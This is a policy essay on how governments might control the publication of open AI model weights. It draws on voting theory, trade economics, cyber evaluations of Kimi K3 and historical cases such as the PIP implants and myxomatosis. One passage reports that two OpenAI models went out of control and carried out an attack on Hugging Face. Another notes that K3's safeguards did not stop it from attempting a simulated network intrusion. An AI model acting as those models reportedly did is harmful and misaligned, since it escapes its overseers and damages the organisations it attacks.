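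Regulators can correct for the unilateralist's curse by becoming more cautious as the number of others who could act grows. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, if only one person can act, they should go ahead whenever they estimate the value of acting to be above zero. If four people could each act, each should go ahead only if their estimate exceeds 1, on a scale where 1 is the typical size of an error. Following national laws doesn't solve the problem, because the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

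The 40% figure applies only if a dangerous model gets ten chances at approval. A developer that must publish from its home country faces one regulator, so the chance of a mistaken approval is 5%. That chance rises if the developer can choose its regulator, for instance by releasing the model through a foreign subsidiary, or if developers in many countries build similar models and each asks its own government for approval.

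For the most capable models, there are currently fewer than ten such countries. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a count of the previous year's significant models: 59 from the US, 35 from China and one each from France and the UK. With only two regulators, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 10%, and it would grow if more countries caught up.

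Regulators also tend to make the same mistakes, since they read the same research and may rely on the same tests. If they always erred together, the chance that at least one of ten regulators approves would fall back to 5%. If instead 4 of the 5 percentage points come from a shared test that misleads everyone, the chance is about 14%.

Import gates protect less well when regulators make the same mistakes. The American and European regulators both missed the fault in the 737 MAX, so the second review did not keep the plane out of Europe. Independent reviews give more chances to catch a fault in an aircraft, but with published weights they give more chances for a dangerous model to be released, because one country's approval is enough.

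Countries could reduce the risk by requiring at least two approvals before publication. With ten independent regulators, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 40% to about 9%. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the reverse problem, in which any one regulator can block a beneficial model. If all ten had to agree and each had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing such a model, it would be blocked about 40% of the time. They find that a majority vote does well in their theoretical model, but they leave open whether everyone affected should have a vote, which would include Kenya, or only those able to act, which would not.

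*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support so much conformity. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have stayed silent if he had deferred to his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that defiance may have helped in the past because societies were too deferential. The second reason seems weaker for AI developers, who already have a strong competitive incentive to release models quickly.

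### What trade economists find about recognition

*A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards* (Costinot, 2008) examines a similar conflict of interest in the trade in ordinary goods by comparing two rules. Mutual recognition lets each government set the standard for its own firms and requires other countries to admit those firms' goods. National treatment, a basic rule of the World Trade Organization, lets each government set the standard for everything sold in its market but requires it to treat foreign and domestic goods alike.

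Costinot's model has two identical countries, each with one firm that sells in both. A firm can make a cheap version that pollutes or a cleaner version that costs more. The pollution harms people in the country where consumers use the product. Consumers won't pay extra for the cleaner version, because one person's choice barely affects total pollution, so firms will make it only if a government requires it.

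Standards are too loose under mutual recognition because a government that requires the cleaner version raises its own firm's costs in both markets but ignores the benefit to people abroad. They are too strict under national treatment because each government ignores the foreign firm's lost profits.

Suppose the cleaner version of a product costs an extra 10% of the most any buyer would pay for the product. By Costinot's equations, governments should require the cleaner version once each polluting unit does damage worth about 13% of that maximum price. Under national treatment they require it somewhat early, at 9.5%, while under mutual recognition they wait until the damage reaches about 30%. Costinot concludes that national treatment is better when much of the trade is in goods that do serious damage.

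A rich country has a further reason to prefer national treatment when it trades with a poorer one. The poorer country may care less about the damage relative to the cost, so mutual recognition would expose the rich country to looser standards.

Under national treatment, an importing country can apply its own standard to foreign products. It cannot effectively do this with published weights, which leaves it much worse placed, in a situation that resembles mutual recognition but that nobody agreed to.

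In his main calculations, Costinot assumes that the damage stays where people use the product. He only briefly considers harm that crosses borders, which complicates the comparison between mutual recognition and national treatment. Under mutual recognition, a government has some reason to care about damage from its exports, because part of that damage comes back. Under national treatment, each government ignores the damage that use in its own market does abroad. This makes it more lenient, which might improve the result, since national treatment is too strict when harm stays local. So the model doesn't show that mutual recognition always becomes worse when harm crosses borders.

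The finding about loose standards also depends on governments being willing to sacrifice their own consumers for their firms' profits. Costinot notes that under some kinds of competition they would have no incentive to do this unless they cared enough about those profits. It seems reasonable to think they do in AI policy, since, according to Loke and Casper, both the US and China value open models for innovation and growth.

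A later economic model by Staiger and colleagues is more favourable to mutual recognition. It assumes that companies adapt their products to local tastes and that governments use regulation to attract foreign companies. If the products harm nobody except perhaps their buyers, mutual recognition can produce the best outcome by stopping governments from using regulation this way. If the products affect other people, governments have to coordinate the details of their regulations. This supports recognition for things like plug shapes much more than for an AI model that helps people hack.

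### Is a comparable model already public?

A developer can answer much of this by saying that attackers already have something just as good. If so, the release adds little risk, and the damage from one more model in the ten-country example might be close to 0 instead of 5. The benefits would shrink too, though a cheaper or more convenient model could still be useful.

In July 2026, before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested how much the model could add. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with GLM-5.2, until then the best open model for hacking, and with the best American closed models. One test measured progress towards attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, including whether a model could run its own code on the target. The other required a 32-step attack on a simulated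 company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2, already public | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on attacks against Chrome's engine | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher than K3 |
| Average step reached in the company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was a real advance over the models anyone could already download. It completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But it never ran its own code in the Chrome test, while the best closed models did so on about half of the tasks. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result applies best to small, badly protected organisations.

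Judging each release only by what it adds to existing models can miss a large total increase in danger. K3.1 Pro, for instance, added little to what DeepSeek's open model already offered attackers, but it was far better at hacking than K3, which Moonshot had published a few months earlier. If each developer may publish whatever roughly matches its rivals' latest release, open models can become far more dangerous without any single release seeming important. Moonshot and DeepSeek are both Chinese, and a government that controls several developers should ask what attackers would have if it had refused all of their releases.

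Closed models show what open models could soon do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures the months between the release of an open model and that of the closed model it matches. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated networks it was nearly seven months behind, though AISI had fewer of these tests. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

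Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Barry used Epoch AI's combined score for hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and counted only publicly available closed models. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 sets of test questions, eight of them private.

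| Source | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

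The larger gap on private tests suggests that public scores overstate the ability of open models, perhaps because developers have trained or tuned them on similar questions. But even ten months is not very long. A government that stops a developer from publishing a model probably only delays attackers, since another developer may well publish a similar one later.

How long a country can delay the best public models by refusing to allow releases depends on who else is publishing. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was about three months behind K3.1 Pro. So if China had stopped all its developers from publishing while American developers continued, it might have delayed the best public models by about three months. If both countries had refused, the delay could have been much longer. "Someone else will publish it" is therefore a strong objection to one country acting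 alone, but a much weaker objection to an agreement between the few leading countries.

Hedlin uses a version of this reply to argue that the US should not ban open models. He thinks Chinese models would spread anyway, and American developers would lose the chance to supply safer ones. He wants the government to promise developers tens of billions of dollars for open models that meet set standards for performance and safety. This could reduce ordinary businesses' demand for riskier models, but an attacker could still choose the most dangerous model available.

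### What a refusal costs poorer countries

A country without its own developers may lose a lot when another government blocks the publication of an open model. Gomes reports that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with GPUs, the chips that run most large models. Elsewhere, an organisation usually has to run a small model on ordinary servers or send its data to a company abroad. An open model lets it keep its data at home and adapt the model to local languages and laws.

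AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Savings on other long tasks with these models should be similar. Cheap models help hospitals and universities with little money, but they also help criminals who want to attack many targets.

Gomes also warns that restrictions can push people towards tools that nobody supervises. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This is good evidence that staff evade workplace bans, but weaker evidence about refusing to publish a model, because people then have no new model to use secretly unless someone else releases one.

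How much poorer countries lose when a government refuses models also depends on which models it refuses. Many organisations with ordinary servers need small models, while the best hacking results come from large ones, so a government could block a few of the most capable models and still allow most of the useful small ones. Poorer countries would still lose something, because developers often distil small models from larger ones. These countries may also have the fewest people and the least money to defend against the attacks that a lenient approval makes possible.

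### Defenders use open models too

When attackers broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its engineers first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models. This required submitting many real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the engineers then switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and login details inside the company.

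OpenAI then announced that two of its own models had gone out of control and carried out the attack (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Hugging Face, an American company, had responded to the attack by these closed American models with the help of an open Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If China had forbidden Z.ai to publish GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have had to find another model in the middle of the attack.

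In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". But the company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could vet defenders in advance and lift the restrictions for them. This would solve part of the problem, though the defenders would still depend on the provider and its government. Cyber defenders in partner countries learned this in June, when they lost access to Anthropic's new models.

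Defenders and attackers don't benefit equally from the same model. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he pointed out that a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can. An attacker also needs only one way in, while the hospital has to fix its old equipment without interrupting treatment.

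This is why a delay of a few months can still be valuable. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Four to seven months may be enough for a browser maker to fix its software and send out an update. A hospital that takes a year to replace a vulnerable machine would still be exposed when the open model was released, whichever country had approved the model.

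## Where else has one decision released a product across many countries?

One German company's certificate allowed a French firm to sell defective breast implants across the EU. A French landowner who wanted fewer rabbits started a rabbit epidemic that spread through most of Europe. In the US, a legal settlement over files for printable guns threatened to undermine state gun laws. The places affected could no longer refuse the product in the usual way. Instead, they supervised whoever made the decision, cleaned up afterwards, or, most effectively, controlled something physical that the product still needed.

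### How one certificate opens the whole EU

Under the EU procedure for medicines, each country that accepts another's approval still issues its own, but medical devices need no second approval. A company that wants to sell a breast implant chooses a notified body, usually a private testing firm, which a member state has authorised and reported to the European Commission. The notified body examines the implant's design file and the factory's quality controls. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the company can put the CE mark on the implant and sell it throughout the EU. Nicolaidis and Shaffer's *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (2005) explains that every member state must recognise the certificate.

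The manufacturer can pick a notified body in any member state and pays that body's fees. The government that authorised the notified body has to supervise it. Other governments can act once the product is on sale. Under the 1993 directive that covered devices at the time, a country that found a device dangerous could immediately take it off its own market and then report this to the Commission.

### The PIP breast implants

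Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, made breast implants in southern France. From 1997 its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-581/18* (2020). TÜV approved PIP's quality system and renewed the certificate after a series of inspections. But PIP was filling many implants with its own cheap silicone gel, which nobody had authorised for medical use.

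TÜV visited the factory 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never reported a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. The French medicines agency discovered the fraud in March 2010, after PIP's implants had ruptured unusually often. By then the company had sold nearly a million of them.

An EU scientific committee estimated that about 400,000 women had received PIP breast implants, according to the European Commission (2013). DW's *PIP breast implants* gives a figure of about 300,000 and reports that PIP exported 80% of its production. Medical Xpress' *French breast implant scare reaches around the world* (2012) reports that the implants reached more than 65 countries. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, reported that nobody knows how many women received them, partly because many travelled abroad for surgery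 and manufacturers kept poor records.

Most of the victims were in Latin America, where no EU rule obliged governments to accept a European certificate. Those countries had import gates, but the implants still got through, much as contaminated syrup did in The Gambia. American women largely escaped harm. The FDA had restricted silicone-gel implants since 1992, and when its inspectors visited PIP's factory in 2000 to look at a different product, filled with salt water, they found serious manufacturing faults. That visit came too early to prove the FDA would have caught the gel fraud, but it suggests that having a second inspector was useful.

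Stopping sales was easy, but dealing with the implants already inside patients was much harder. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, the company suspended PIP's certificates as soon as the fraud came to light, and France took the implants off the market. France did not advise its 30,000 affected women to have the implants removed until 23 December 2011, 21 months after the fraud was discovered. More than half eventually did. French authorities also counted 7,500 women who had suffered a malfunction, leak, infection or inflammation.

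### Who paid for the implants?

PIP went into liquidation in 2011. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence and died in 2019. PIP's implants had crossed the border freely, but its liability insurance covered only harm that occurred in France. A German patient argued that this discriminated against her by nationality. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2020 that she couldn't use EU discrimination law against the policy, because EU law neither required device makers to have such insurance nor regulated it.

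That left TÜV, which argued that a notified body had to check the manufacturer's procedures, not test the finished implants. The EU's highest court had partly supported this view in 2017, ruling that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but had to take all necessary steps if there were signs that a device might break the rules.

The French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV had missed such signs. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence found in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) that it had. PIP bought its approved gel from a single supplier, and bought far too little for the number of implants it made. TÜV could have discovered this by comparing purchases with production. The mismatch would have justified surprise inspections, which the court thought would certainly have exposed the fraud.

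The court upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women. It rejected the claims of another 6,205 because their papers did not show that they had the model TÜV had certified. A few months later, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also held TÜV liable, but only for a limited period, so several hundred women, including Colombians, Venezuelans and Britons, lost their claims. In May 2023, France's highest court overturned that limit, confirmed TÜV's liability and sent the unresolved cases to a court in Lyon.

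Full compensation has been slow. *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (Reuters, 2023) reports that lawyers for 13 of the women said their clients had won an average of €16,555 each, nearly 13 years after the fraud came to light. Paying that much to 400,000 women would cost about €6.6 billion, although many of them never had a rupture.

The EU has since repaired some of these weaknesses. A 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Patients must get a card identifying their implant, and manufacturers must be able to cover their potential liability. These rules strengthen supervision of the single decision that releases a product across the EU, but member states still don't make a second decision of their own.

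### Why governments tolerate recognition

Nicolaidis and Shaffer argue that recognition is acceptable to governments because they manage it. A government has four ways to do so:

1. It can set conditions in advance, such as equivalent safety standards and competent laboratories.
2. It can make acceptance less automatic, for example by accepting foreign test data but keeping the final approval.
3. It can narrow what the foreign supplier may do, or which customers it may serve.
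4. It can keep safeguards for afterwards, such as monitoring, a way to settle disputes and the right to withdraw.

A government can be lenient on one of these if it is strict on another. For instance, a government that doubts a partner's standards can start with a narrow agreement and widen it as the two sides learn to trust each other. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call the right to withdraw the "nuclear option". Governments rarely want to use it, but they find it easier to sign an agreement when they have it.

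An importing country can neither refuse published weights nor recall them, so it can use only the first of these methods, setting conditions in advance. Those conditions work only if the publishing country agrees to apply them.

Nicolaidis and Shaffer saw in 2005 that technology could defeat the right to withdraw. They asked how Britain could stop its citizens from watching foreign television channels by satellite. Britain had already tried in 1993, with a pornographic channel called Red Hot Television broadcast from the Continent. The government could not block the signal, so it criminalized advertising the channel or supplying the equipment needed to decode it. This was a workable import gate because viewers needed a smart card, but no such card is needed to use a downloaded model.

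They conclude that an agreement may still be worthwhile, since the alternative is often to live with foreign rules and have no say in them. This is a good reason for a country to talk to governments that permit publication, but a weaker reason to promise them recognition, because the country would be consenting without the safeguard that normally makes consent tolerable.

### A virus released on one French estate

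Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its enormous rabbit population. The virus comes from South America and causes myxomatosis, which killed 99.8% of infected rabbits in experiments, according to the Natural History Museum's *Darwin's rabbit is revealing how the animals became immune to myxomatosis*.

Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a French bacteriologist, heard of the Australian success and wanted to repeat it on his 600-acre estate at Maillebois, west of Paris. In June 1952 he injected two rabbits with virus from a laboratory in Lausanne. According to Amusing Planet (2024), 98% of the estate's rabbits died within six weeks. Armand-Delille had expected the virus to stay on his enclosed land, but an infected rabbit was found 50 km away.

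Within two years myxomatosis had killed about 90% of the rabbits in France. The World Organisation for Animal Health's guide *What is myxomatosis?* describes its rapid spread across continental Europe and into the UK. It reached England in 1953, according to TheScienceBreaker's *How to survive a viral apocalypse*. British officials fenced off the first outbreak, in Kent, and killed the rabbits inside, but the disease got out. Some farmers spread it by carrying sick rabbits onto their own land. Parliament made it a crime to spread the disease deliberately in 1954, too late to make much difference.

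No government had approved the release. In 1955 a French court fined Armand-Delille 5,000 francs, then about $14. The next year a former head of the forestry service gave him a gold medal, because foresters and farmers were delighted to be rid of the rabbits. Hunters and rabbit breeders were not pleased, and in Spain the Iberian lynx lost most of its prey.

Countries had almost no substitute for an import gate. Owners could vaccinate pet and farmed rabbits, but nobody could do much for wild ones. The epidemic later weakened by itself. Rabbits with milder strains lived longer, which gave mosquitoes and fleas more time to spread those strains, and the surviving rabbits became more resistant.

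New Zealand had a better chance of keeping out another rabbit virus, because it is an island with strict biosecurity and it had time to decide. In 1995 a calicivirus escaped from Australian trials on Wardang Island, and Australia then released it officially. New Zealand farmers asked their government to let them import it, and the government refused in July 1997. By late August the virus was killing rabbits in Otago, because farmers had smuggled it in and were making more by mixing dead rabbits' organs in kitchen blenders. The government soon made the practice legal.

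The New Zealand farmers are a closer parallel to people who download a banned model than the French rabbits are. New Zealand's import gate failed because a few farmers wanted the product badly, needed only a little of it, and could make more at home. Someone who runs a banned model in private has less reason to fear being caught than the farmers did, because the effects of their product were bound to be noticed.

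### Prior consent and gene drives

The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty in force since 2003, gives countries an import gate for living organisms modified by modern biotechnology. More than 170 countries have joined, but the US has not. Before someone first ships a modified organism to a country for release into the environment, the importing government must receive a written notice with a risk assessment. It has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and should normally decide within 270 days. It may refuse even if the science is uncertain, and its silence doesn't count as consent.

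This works for a sack of modified seed, which has an exporter and a destination, but it works poorly for a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population.

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring. Suppose a mosquito inherits a gene drive from one parent. In the cells that make its eggs or sperm, the drive produces an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so both chromosomes carry the drive and nearly all the offspring inherit it.

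If this copying succeeds a fraction *c* of the time and the drive doesn't harm the mosquito, the drive's share of the population's genes rises from *q* to *q* + *cq*(1 − *q*) in each generation. With *c* at 0.95, a drive that starts at 1% reaches about 98% after nine generations, which can take mosquitoes less than a year. An ordinary harmless gene would stay at around 1%. A drive would spread more slowly in the wild, where populations are scattered.

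Researchers hope to use gene drives mainly against malaria. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London reported that a gene drive had wiped out caged mosquito populations within 11 generations by leaving females unable to reproduce. No country is known to have approved the release of a gene drive into the wild.

If Burkina Faso released such mosquitoes and they flew into Mali, nobody would have exported them. Under the Cartagena Protocol, the flight would probably count as an unintentional movement, which doesn't require Mali's consent. Burkina Faso would have to assess the risk beforehand, try to prevent such movements and notify neighbours that might be affected. Some lawyers argue that the movement is intentional if the organism is bound to cross the border, but the treaty's approval procedure is still written for shipments.

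A supplementary treaty, in force since 2018, covers liability for damage from modified organisms. It mostly leaves countries to require clean-up under their own laws, but a gene drive might be impossible to clean up. Researchers have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite the first, but this would also spread by itself and might leave parts of the original behind. Others are designing drives that stop spreading after some generations. This seems more promising, because it would give neighbouring countries some protection without requiring them to remove the modified mosquitoes themselves.

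For now, the country where a gene drive would be released has the effective control over it. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government ordered Target Malaria, a research project that hopes eventually to use gene drives, to stop its work in the country. The government could do this because the project had not released a gene drive. Neighboring Mali had no comparable power over the project, whether or not it wanted the mosquitoes.

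### When the US treated encryption as a weapon

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required companies to get a State Department licence to export it, because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

US rules generally let companies export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. Netscape, the leading browser maker, therefore had a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for most of the world. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version in eight days with about 120 computers. The American version had 2^88 times as many possible keys.

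The export rules restrained Netscape, which had a business to lose, but not people who gave strong encryption away. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. The rules also exempted printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code in books. Volunteers in Europe legally rebuilt one version by scanning more than 6,000 printed pages.

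Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged the licensing rules in court. In May 1999 a panel of appeals judges agreed that source code was speech and that the rules restrained it unconstitutionally. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it never became binding precedent.

Businesses had also complained for years about losing sales to foreign competitors. In January 2000 the government gave way and let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most customers after a single review. Anyone could post public encryption source code online without checking who downloaded it, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address.

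Some countries had their own import gates. France required official permission to use strong encryption until 1999, when it allowed keys of up to 128 bits because the restrictions were hurting French business. Anyone in France could download PGP, so the rule had mainly restricted companies that wanted to obey the law.

The American controls did slow the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, but they also left lasting security weaknesses. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys introduced in the 1990s to comply with the controls, and that attackers could make modern browsers use them, which exposed Americans as well as people in other countries.

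Unlike the lenient home government in the ten-country example, the publishing country in this case had the strongest reason to be cautious, because it would lose intelligence when foreigners used the product. In hindsight, the US was probably too cautious. Police and spies did lose access to some messages, but strong encryption now protects banking, shopping and medical records almost everywhere, so an irreversible release can be a good one.

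### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published files for 3D-printing a mostly plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told Wilson to take the files down, because posting weapons data online might amount to exporting it without a licence. He complied, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

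Wilson sued, and the government won the early rulings. In mid-2018 the government unexpectedly settled, agreeing to let the group publish its files and to pay the group almost $40,000. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued at the end of July to block the settlement.

The states were in much the same position as an importing country. They could not stop the files at their borders, just as the US could not stop the digital models of teeth from Pakistan. New Jersey could require a background check for anyone who bought a pistol in a shop, but it had no way to check someone who printed one at home. The printed gun would have no serial number, and a mostly plastic one might pass through a metal detector. The states argued that a federal decision about exports would defeat their own gun laws.

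Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the settlement a day after the states sued. In 2019 he ruled that the State Department had acted unlawfully, partly because it had not properly explained why it no longer considered the files dangerous. The government tried again in 2020 by moving control of most of these files to the Commerce Department. Lasnik blocked that too, but an appeals court overruled him two to one in 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

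The states lost in court but got part of what they wanted. The Commerce Department's rules still require a licence to post files online if a machine can use them directly to make the frame or receiver, the main part of a gun. But the rules cover exports, and after the first injunction Wilson offered the files to Americans by mail.

Foreign designers have published files as well. A designer in Germany created the FGC-9, a 3D-printable gun released in 2020, and deliberately avoided parts that European law restricts. Rebels in Myanmar have built and used it. American rules could not have prevented its publication.

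Files for printing guns have made gun laws easier to evade, but countries can still punish people for making or owning the guns. Japan sent a man to prison for two years in 2014 after he printed pistols and posted videos of them. Police can seize a printed gun like any other, and in most countries its owner still has to find ammunition.

### How do these cases compare with open weights?

| Product | Who can copy it? | Recall | Traceability | Must it be present to do harm? |
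|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP implants | A manufacturer | Sales stopped quickly, but removal needed surgery | Poor, though records existed | Yes |
| Myxoma virus | It multiplies in rabbits | None | Sick rabbits were easy to see | Yes |
| Gene drives | They spread by breeding | Perhaps, with a second drive | Genetic tests could find them | Yes |
| Encryption software | Anyone | None | Almost none | No |
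| Printed-gun files | Anyone, though making the gun takes equipment | None for the files; police can seize guns | Almost none for the files; guns lack serial numbers | Yes, as a finished gun |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough storage | None for private copies | Checksums identify exact copies but not their owners | Often not |

Open weights are most like the gun files in how people copy them. But someone who downloads a gun file still has to make the gun, which the police can find, whereas a model is ready to use on any computer that can run it.

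The organisms are harder to contain than a model because they spread without help. A model does nothing unless someone chooses to run it, so governments can reduce its use by persuading companies and the public to avoid it. But a virus or a mosquito has to reach a country before it can do damage there, which may give the country time to vaccinate or to watch for its arrival. A hacker can use a model to attack someone in another country without bringing the model there.

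PIP's implants were the easiest of these products to control. The certifier was a large company with a known address, officials could stop sales, and surgeons could remove the implants. Even so, the fraud lasted about nine years, and many of the victims were still in court 13 years after it was discovered. If a government wrongly approved publishing a model, the victims would have less evidence. They might not be able to find out which model an attacker had used, let alone who had modified it.

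Of these products, only encryption software could harm a country without entering it. The US tried to control its own developers because keeping foreign programs out would not have prevented that harm.

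## Which governments now control the publication of weights at its source?

China has gone furthest. Since 16 October 2026, Chinese developers have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before they publish the weights of certain advanced models. The ministry also wants to require a licence, which it plans to grant almost automatically. The US reviews new frontier models before release, but in August 2026 the review was voluntary and reportedly left out American open-weight models. Neither system gives other countries a finding that an open model is safe for them.

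### Why control moves to the developer's own country

Before a developer publishes a model, it holds the only copies, and its own government knows where to find it. China could fine Moonshot, close its offices or detain its managers, while Kenya can't do any of this. Even the EU, whose AI Act covers foreign developers, might never collect a fine from one with no European business. So when import gates are weak, the government that can stop a developer from uploading a model has the most power over it. Source control means a rule that binds the developer at home before publication.

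Controls on publishing weights at the source are fairly easy to enforce, because few companies can train a leading model and most of them are in the US or China. But everyone else has to accept what those two governments decide, or their failure to decide.

Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's government could already stop its companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That may be right, but officials could also have let a model through without looking at it closely.

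Webster sees several reasons for China to tolerate open releases. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors to Chinese start-ups and undercut expensive American models. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change the government's mind, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, since the government already monitors the internet closely. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

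Officials were already discussing restrictions that month. Reuters reported that these might cover both closed and open models, according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar panels and 5 biomedicine. The proposal appears in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement No. 48.

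The ministries would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict the other 26, a spokesperson explained in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft list item by item, reports that a large model would count as restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.
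- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well over the size limit. A much smaller model could also need a licence if its performance ranks high enough. Because rankings change, a model that needs a licence in December might not need one in March.

The draft would also ban exports of models of any size trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". It would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that helps people find software flaws. Advanced AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, would need an export licence if they can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and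 use at least 200 tools.

The list is still a draft, but the duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement. It lasts until the final list comes into force, and it covers exports already under way. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list. They must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and also if its owner or controller changes to a foreign one. A developer therefore can't avoid registering by selling itself to a company in Singapore.

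The main questions on the form concern the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. These suit a factory owner selling a manufacturing process to one foreign customer. A developer that publishes weights has no particular recipient or destination to name and will not know most of the eventual uses.

### How DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

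The first registrations took about a week. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translates the post as saying they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese wording in Jiemian News' *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) is closer to saying they had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. The English wording suggests that an official approved the models, but registration under the announcement is not a licence.

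MiniMax confirmed its own registration the next day in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange. According to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), the registration covered some models MiniMax had recently released and others it expected to release. A company can therefore register a model before anyone outside the company has seen the final version.

Public comments closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December, which would leave the registration duty in force. Large releases have continued. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) described it as the largest open model in the world. It must therefore also exceed the draft's size limit, and Moonshot presumably had to register it.

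### A licence for one customer, but not for everyone

A Chinese company can make the same restricted model available abroad in several ways, and the ministry plans to treat them differently:

| How the model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a connection to the company's servers | Outside the controls on exporting models |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls on exporting models |
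| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| On other servers abroad | Licence |
| As newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson said the automatic licence lets companies report an export and proceed more or less at once. The licence presumably doesn't apply to technologies on the banned part of the list.

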